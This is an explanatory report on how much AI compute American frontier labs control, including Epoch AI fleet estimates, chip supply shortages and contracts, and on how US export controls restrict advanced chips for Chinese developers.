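# Access to Advanced Chips among Frontier AI Labs, and the Effect of Export Controls on Chinese Developers

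## What AI chips do, how they are counted and how exports are restricted

AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Frontier labs, the developers whose best models are among the most capable of the day, have very unequal access to them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that each of the five largest American developers had the use of chips equal to between 0.6 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. Chinese developers have far fewer, partly because since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China. They train on weakened export versions, Chinese-made chips, chips rented abroad and, in some cases, smuggled chips. Their best models trail the American ones by some months, and analysts disagree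 about how much of that lag is due to their limited access to chips.

### Why training takes thousands of chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly as the model works through text. Nearly all of this work is multiplying numbers and adding up the products, which a chip can do for many numbers at once. But there are too many operations for a few chips to handle. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and real runs get well below that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of the peak for the main phase of training. At 25%, an illustrative run of 10^25 operations would take one chip almost 1,300 years and 10,000 chips about 47 days.

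Those ten thousand chips have to work together, because each holds only part of the model or part of the data and must keep exchanging results with the others, and if the links between them are slow, they sit waiting. The hardware site ServeTheHome reported that Google's TPU 8t, a chip for training, comes in groups of 9,600 that share 2 petabytes of memory.

AI developers use their computing power, or compute, for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, they test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. A final training run produces a model for release. Inference means running a finished model, mostly to answer users. The term "research compute" covers experiments and final training runs.

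Final training runs account for a small share of what labs spend on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% went to the final runs of released models. They compared this with two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million, about 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs.

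These shares are loose. Denain and Wu work from the published size of each run to its price:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

With their ranges for the share achieved and the price ($1.50 to $3.00 an hour), the run of 10^25 operations above would cost $12 million to $56 million. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is a guess. The figures also measure spending, not operations. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, the final run would be the main expense only if the figures for all three companies were badly wrong.

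Experiments take so much compute because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that testing whether it scales requires a lot of compute. A lab that learns from others which methods work can skip part of this search and reach a similar model with less compute. That knowledge doesn't reduce the compute needed for inference, which grows with the number of users. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, with a higher share for research the year before.

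### The supply chain and the shortage of 2026

Nvidia designs the chips that most labs use and sells them to anyone who may legally buy them. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, with help from the chip company Broadcom. Amazon designs Trainium, and Huawei designs Ascend. The American designers all rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their AI chips. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry.

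A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Manufacturers join the two in a separate step called advanced packaging; TSMC's version is CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM.

Nearly every one of these stages is short of capacity in 2026, and one missing part is enough to delay a chip whose silicon is ready. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, July 2026) reported that Nvidia and its competitors could not get enough of TSMC's advanced production lines or its packaging. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) found both still scarce, with Nvidia and Apple taking the most and Amazon's chip unit gaining a larger allotment. Broadcom also lists optical parts and circuit boards as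 constraints, according to *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 4 December).

The memory shortage may take longest to fix. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that SK Hynix has reportedly sold its whole output for 2026 and that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory this year. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start producing. CSIS cites forecasts that the shortage will last through at least 2027, and DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026), from November, mentions 2030. Demand also keeps rising. Five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that to rise another 75% in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

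To get chips, a lab therefore needs both money and a place in the queue, either its own or that of a supplier who ordered early. When TSMC makes a chip for a Chinese customer, it uses capacity that an American customer may also want, which is why American export licences deal with questions of supply.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Large fleets mix chips of several makes and ages, so a plain count is a poor measure of their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a database of the chips that leading developers use, therefore converts its counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

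An 8-bit format stores each number in eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second, so developers have been moving towards shorter formats. Some newer chips can use 4-bit numbers. H100e excludes the extra speed from 4-bit numbers, which is defensible because some parts of training need more precision.

The larger omissions from H100e are memory and the links between chips. A processor can only multiply numbers that have reached it from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its actual speed. Google gives its TPU 8i 288 gigabytes of HBM and a large amount of on-chip memory to keep the processors from sitting idle, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but slower links, so it still counts as exactly one H100e. Denain and Wu had to correct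 for this by hand, assuming that labs with H800s achieve a smaller share of the peak.

That share also depends on a lab's software and engineers. A lab that gets 35% of peak performance from its chips does more than twice the work of a lab that gets 15% from an identical fleet. Code tuned for Nvidia's chips needs reworking before it runs well on a TPU or an Ascend. Epoch AI cautions that H100e does not perfectly reflect real performance across chip types. The measure is precise enough to distinguish a fleet from one five times its size, but not to establish a 20% difference between a lab on TPUs and a lab on Nvidia chips. The underlying fleet estimates, which Epoch AI mostly infers from electrical power and spending, can also be off by much more than 20%.

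### Owning chips and using them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Such companies, known as hyperscalers, own very large data centres, and most of them rent out part of the capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, which is also a competitor.

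A lab does not necessarily get to use all the chips its parent company owns. Google's chips serve its lab, Google DeepMind, but also its search and advertising systems and its cloud customers, and outsiders can only guess how they are divided. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes, as a first guess, that the labs at Google and Meta each get about half of what their parents own. On that assumption, the five developers with the most compute together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

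Confusing figures for chip ownership with figures for chip use can mislead by a factor of two or more. Ownership figures can also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip when its maker books the sale, which can be weeks or months before the chip is running in a data centre. For China, the database leaves out smuggled chips and assigns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to their foreign owners, so an estimate of "Chinese compute" based on such data covers only lawful purchases.

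### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls. It sorts chips chiefly by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines this as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count the step as two operations, so in practice one can take the speed from the data sheet and multiply it by the bit length. For the H100 that gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed and the result is the same, 989 × 16. Where formats give different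 results, the highest one counts. Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zeros, and BIS disregards those.

The 2023 rule set the main TPP limit at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. A second test divides TPP by the chip's area, which also catches small chips with high performance for their size. Like H100e, TPP measures arithmetic and doesn't account for memory, so BIS has added rules that do. It restricted exports of HBM itself in December 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes, and a January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

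A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to a listed country must first apply to BIS. The application names the product, the buyer and the use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant can show why its case is an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts with no default answer, and they can still refuse.

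Until January 2026, the presumption of denial applied to all such sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved a middle tier of chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. In return, exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from them. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it thought companies were more likely to apply when refusal was not the default. The presumption of denial still applies to more powerful chips, and to middle-tier chips sold to Chinese-owned companies outside China or shipped to China from third countries.

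Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the US can restrict their sale through the foreign direct product rule. According to Fox Business' *What is 'FDPR' and why is the US using it*, the rule dates from 1959 and gives the US government power over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It covers the output of advanced foundries because they depend on American design software and machinery. The legal commentary *United States Announces Export Controls* points out that the October 2022 controls used the rule to cut off China's indirect access through foreign chipmakers as well as its direct purchases. TSMC still produced chips that ended up with Huawei, a case that CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* connects with later duties on foundries to check their customers.

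For four years the licence system dealt mainly with where a chip went and who bought it. Meanwhile, some Chinese companies used advanced chips in data centres in other countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers this remote access. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

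## OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta: Nvidia-based fleets and unequal results

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American labs were using at the end of 2025. By these estimates, OpenAI used the most and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), used the least. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains the method and adds estimates for the end of 2024. The table gives medians in thousands of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

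| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 615 (551–700) |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders have to guess how the parent companies divide their chips. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because nearly all its chips were at two known sites, though the model run in the documentation gives 635,000 instead of 615,000. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

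Epoch AI has not updated these counts since September, but later spending figures are available. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the order of the labs may have changed.

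### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting these figures into a number of chips requires knowing which chips OpenAI has and how much power each uses.

A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds about 14% for the other computing equipment in the building, for a total of 1,453 watts. The GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e. A gigawatt can therefore power about 690,000 H100e of H100s or 1.2 million H100e of GB200s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s and 2.3 million if all were GB200s.

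Epoch AI doesn't know the actual mix of chips in OpenAI's fleet, so it assumes that each year OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. This is reasonable because OpenAI rents mostly on contracts of several years, so old chips stay in its fleet as new ones arrive. On this assumption, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. OpenAI's power grew about 9.5 times over the same period, and the rest of the increase came from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

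The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment or the whole data centre, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on their covering only the computing equipment. If they cover the whole data centre, OpenAI had just over a million H100e, which would be surprisingly few for what it reportedly paid.

Those payments provide the cross-check. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the spending rose throughout the year, Epoch AI first estimates the annual rate that OpenAI had reached by December and then divides by the price of a chip:

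H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

This gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The close match with the power-based estimate is partly luck, since the same method gives 506,000 for the end of 2024, about a third more than the power-based estimate for that date. An error of 25% or 30% in the 2025 figure would not be surprising. Both methods also probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could add as much as another quarter.

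### OpenAI's supply contracts

Cloud companies charge much less per year to a customer who commits for longer. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared prices from company disclosures and found that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts across the industry brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt when spread over five years, so a five-year contract can cover the whole investment. The customer gets a low price and a place in the queue, but must keep paying even if demand for its models falls or better chips appear.

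OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. With newer chips, that would mean about four times the computing power of a year earlier.

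OpenAI has signed contracts worth far more than one year's budget. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count by a small tracking site, put them at $730.4 billion in November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The total takes contracts at face value and includes upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. Most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. Even so, $730 billion would pay for more than 14 years of compute at the 2026 rate, so OpenAI can meet these commitments on a normal schedule only if its spending keeps multiplying.

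Newer deals are also with companies that build data centres for OpenAI to rent. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described a move from building to renting in June. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that OpenAI leased the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August. Ten gigawatts is more than five times OpenAI's total power capacity at the end of 2025, but a lease does not mean that the data centres are built or the chips are running.

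OpenAI, which still runs mainly on Nvidia chips, is also trying to depend less on them. In October 2025 it agreed to a 6-gigawatt programme with AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs. The deal gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. On 16 November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X chips over six years (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). TensorWave has only 35 megawatts installed today, and the first of the new capacity is due in 2027 (Nexithon Technologies, *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan*, 2026).

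### Colossus: a large fleet that went up for rent

Musk's lab built its own data centres instead of renting, and built them unusually fast. Colossus 1, near Memphis, Tennessee, had 100,000 chips running in September 2024. By the end of 2025 it held 200,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 30,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks the construction of a second site through satellite images and company filings. The site started with 110,000 Blackwells in October 2025 and had about 440,000 by June 2026, or 1.1 million H100e. To get electricity quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

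This compute went into very large training runs. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, lists Grok 4 as the largest run on record at about 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25, roughly an eighth as much. Grok 4 was near the top of several public benchmarks when it came out in July 2025, but GPT-5 matched it a month later. The estimates are rough because labs now disclose little about their training, but imprecision alone is unlikely to account for an eightfold difference.

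In May 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX stock-market filing quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists Colossus 1 at more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. Anthropic badly needed the GPUs, and had been making subscribers use up their allowance faster at busy hours (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). It lifted this restriction for Pro and Max subscribers when it announced the deal.

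Google then agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. Fortune (2026) calculated that the contracts with Anthropic and Google could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. Reflection, a smaller AI developer, is paying $150 million a month for chips at Colossus 2, according to Wccftech. If Google's GPUs are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour, well above the $1.30 to $1.60 that three-year contracts cost in August 2025.

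Musk said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor, because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, attributes the lease to technical problems. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the site had an ageing network and several generations of chips. The two accounts are compatible, since these problems would have been a good reason to move training to Colossus 2.

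Mixing chip types slows training because every chip must finish a step before any can start the next, so the faster chips wait for the slowest. Inference is less affected because one user's request doesn't depend on another's. An operator can send each request to a group of identical chips and let each group run at its own speed. Anthropic could therefore make good use of a site that SpaceXAI found awkward.

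Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an analysis by the South Korean firm Mirae Asset Securities that xAI was reportedly using just 11% of the cluster's theoretical computing power, while Meta and Google usually reach 40% or more. If so, Colossus 1's 276,000 H100e did about as much work as 76,000 would have done at 40%. The figure is second-hand, though, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from slow training and how much from chips that stood idle because Grok had too few users, which would be a commercial problem rather than a technical one.

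The rentals have also reduced the compute available to SpaceXAI. Fortune counts about 325,000 GPUs for Anthropic, which implies that about 105,000 are at Colossus 2. Subtracting those and Google's 110,000 from Colossus 2's June fleet leaves about 570,000 H100e, slightly less than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Construction has continued since then, and Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, at 1,246 megawatts. At June's ratio of chips to power, the expansion would add about 350,000 H100e. SpaceXAI probably has more compute than a year ago, but much less than its parent's building programme would suggest.

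According to the filing in May, SpaceXAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, so the company hasn't given up on frontier models. But *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money from these rentals, and quotes Musk: "Sell compute because we can't compete".

### Meta's two uses for its chips

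Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Nvidia chips made up 1.84 million of that, and AMD chips made up most of the rest. But some of Meta's chips were still in storage or awaiting installation, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.7 million H100e were running, nearly the same as OpenAI's whole fleet.

Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops Meta's frontier models, has to share the company's chips with the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. These systems are also large AI models, and Meta trains some of them on thousands of GPUs. They support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year, so using a chip to improve them brings a fairly certain return, while the return from training a new language model is less certain.

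Epoch AI assumes that the lab gets just over half of the running chips, or about 890,000 H100e. Adding about 90,000 rented from cloud companies brings the total to roughly 1 million. The assumed share is the weak part of the estimate. Epoch AI admits the choice is rough and gives a range of 33% to 80%. Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that category includes much besides AI chips. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems took 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

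A chip shortage is unlikely to explain Meta's trouble with its models in 2025. In 2024, Meta released Llama 3 405B, which it had trained on 16,000 H100s with about twice the operations used for GPT-4. By the end of that year, it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for the next generation, Llama 4. It trained the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s but never released it. Epoch AI estimates that training the preview version took about 5 × 10^25 operations, close to its estimate for GPT-5.

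Meta responded mainly by hiring. It spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and it offered leading researchers very large pay packages. Mark Zuckerberg also promised the new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had 760,000 H100e, the most Epoch AI had observed at any data centre. That month Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up with the frontier.

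### Similar fleets, different models

At the end of 2024 Anthropic, Meta's lab and xAI each had an estimated 200,000 to 250,000 H100e, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Eighteen months later their positions were very different. In May 2026 Epoch AI treated Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders in language models, with Google DeepMind behind them in coding by AI agents but still in contention. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Meta had shelved its largest model, and xAI had done the largest known training run and was renting its first data centre to Anthropic.

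The amount of compute each lab started with can't explain these differences. Anthropic's fleet grew faster in 2025, to nearly twice the size of SpaceXAI's, but partly because its success brought in money from investors and customers to rent more chips. Even at the end of the year, Anthropic had no clear compute advantage over Meta's lab.

How each lab used its chips probably mattered more. If Grok 4's run used 16-bit numbers, it would have occupied all of Colossus 1 for about two months at 35% of peak speed, or more than six months at 11%. The chips couldn't have run experiments during that time. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments. If those experiments produced better methods, that would fit GPT-5's results with an eighth of Grok 4's compute. However, this is an inference from two models, and the labs publish too little to test it.

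Method and talent are even harder to separate, because researchers bring their methods with them. Meta's hiring suggests that its management thought a shortage of talented researchers was the main constraint. In May 2026, less than a year after the hiring began, it was not yet clear whether management was right, because a new team needs time to run experiments and then train a model.

A lab still needs a large fleet. The three strongest American labs each had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and Anthropic had to ration usage in 2026 despite having one of the largest fleets in the world. A good model creates demand that only more chips can meet. Labs with such models then rent more chips, even from competitors.

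### How much of the world's compute the labs use

The five medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all of those were running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five labs used 38% of them. If they take six months, 12 million were running, and the share is 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs together used less than half is therefore likely but not certain.

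The rest went to smaller developers of language models, to companies that run openly available models, to recommendation systems, and to AI for images, video, biology and robotics. It matters to the leading labs because they can grow faster than the industry only by taking over compute that others would have used. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% and both rates continue. After t years their share is

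20% × (4/3)^t

which gives about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. If Google DeepMind and the others grow as fast, the room runs out sooner.

Signs of this competition appeared in 2026. Prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May, and Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Better hardware and software relieve some of the pressure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown only 2.6 times.

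Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, their fleets can grow only as fast as the world's total. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that for the fleets to keep quadrupling after that point, this spending would have to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper computing. That could happen only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Otherwise the fleets' growth would slow but not stop, because even constant spending adds new and better chips every year.

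## Google and Anthropic: frontier models on different kinds of chip

The leading American labs use different kinds of chip. OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta's lab run mostly on Nvidia GPUs. Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs its Claude models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both compete at or near the frontier, so a lab can evidently do so without relying on Nvidia. But the alternatives take years of engineering, and a lab that can use several kinds of chip still has to find someone willing to supply them.

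### DeepMind's share of Google's chips

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned TPUs equivalent to 3.73 million Nvidia H100s in computing power, and Nvidia chips equivalent to another 1.23 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. The other American hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia chips.

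Epoch AI counts only 69% of Google's chips as installed and working, or 3.42 million H100e. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, which left half for its own products and research. DeepMind's models run in both halves. Businesses mostly use Gemini through Google Cloud, while the consumer chatbot, the AI answers in Google Search and DeepMind's research use the internal half. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

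0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

This gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100e.

The cloud figure is low because Google Cloud also rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. Epoch AI reasons that Gemini for businesses can't have needed more than a million H100e, since Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than Google did and probably ran all its inference on less than that. The main evidence for the internal half is spending. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 under a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research. That is almost 90% of OpenAI's whole research and development budget. But Google also needs AI chips for search, maps, translation and an advertising business about as large as Meta's.

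The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If half the chips serve the cloud business, only 10% would be left for advertising, search and the Gemini chatbot, which is hard to believe. Either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things. Google didn't say whether its figure of half refers to power, money or operations. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's share ranges from 32% to 67%.

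### What Google saves with its own chips

Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin by designing its own TPUs, though it still pays Broadcom for helping design them. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200. The TPUv7 is slightly slower, so the saving per H100e is just under 40%. DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's margin either. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 per H100e-hour, while three-year rentals of Nvidia chips started at $1.30 in 2025. A difference of 30 cents per hour comes to more than $4 billion a year for 1.58 million H100e running continuously.

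Google can also design its chips to suit its models. Google says it sized the on-chip memory of the TPU 8i for the intermediate results that reasoning models store while they work. A smaller company would struggle to copy this, because designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes ten thousand or a million. Google still buys Nvidia chips, presumably for cloud customers who prefer them, and Google Cloud offers Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems alongside its own TPUs.

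### Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025

For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from OpenAI's memo to its investors, which put its competitor at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1,377 megawatts. It assumes that Trainium2 chips drew 52% of that power. A megawatt runs about 754 H100e of Trainium2, or 977 H100e of Nvidia chips and TPUs, which are about equally efficient. Weighting these by their shares gives about 860 H100e per megawatt, or 865 once Epoch AI allows for the uncertainty in each figure:

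1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW = 1.19 million H100e

The guess about the mix matters little. With 20% Trainium2 the total would be 1.3 million, and with 80% it would be 1.11 million.

Much of the Trainium2 is at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* reported roughly 500,000 chips there when it opened. Epoch AI counts about 700,000 by the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e, and thinks another 200,000 H100e at an Amazon site in Mississippi probably serve Anthropic too. The calculation above implies about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2, which is consistent with these figures but not a fully independent check, because Epoch AI used Rainier to estimate Trainium2's share.

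Anthropic's spending fits the estimate of 1.19 million H100e less well. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, but has about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, according to the memo. If fleet size were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have only about 730,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Two things could explain the difference: Trainium and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia chips, and much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year. If they don't explain all of it, the estimate is too high.

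### The contracts of 2026

Demand for Anthropic's agents Claude Code and Cowork then grew faster than the company expected, and it "scrambled" for capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The deals cover 14.8 gigawatts, more than ten times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, as ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) relays. Much of this capacity doesn't exist yet.

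Anthropic's largest deals are for chips other than Nvidia's. In April it committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon for Trainium chips and up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The same month, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPUs from 2027. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the amount at 5 gigawatts. In July Anthropic added a fourth kind of chip with a deal for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). It turned to SpaceX for Nvidia chips that were already running.

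Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and its prospectus gives firmer figures. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that these commitments include minimum payments to three cloud companies, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Google is due at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver, so if a data centre is late, it has to wait for the capacity but doesn't pay for it in the meantime.

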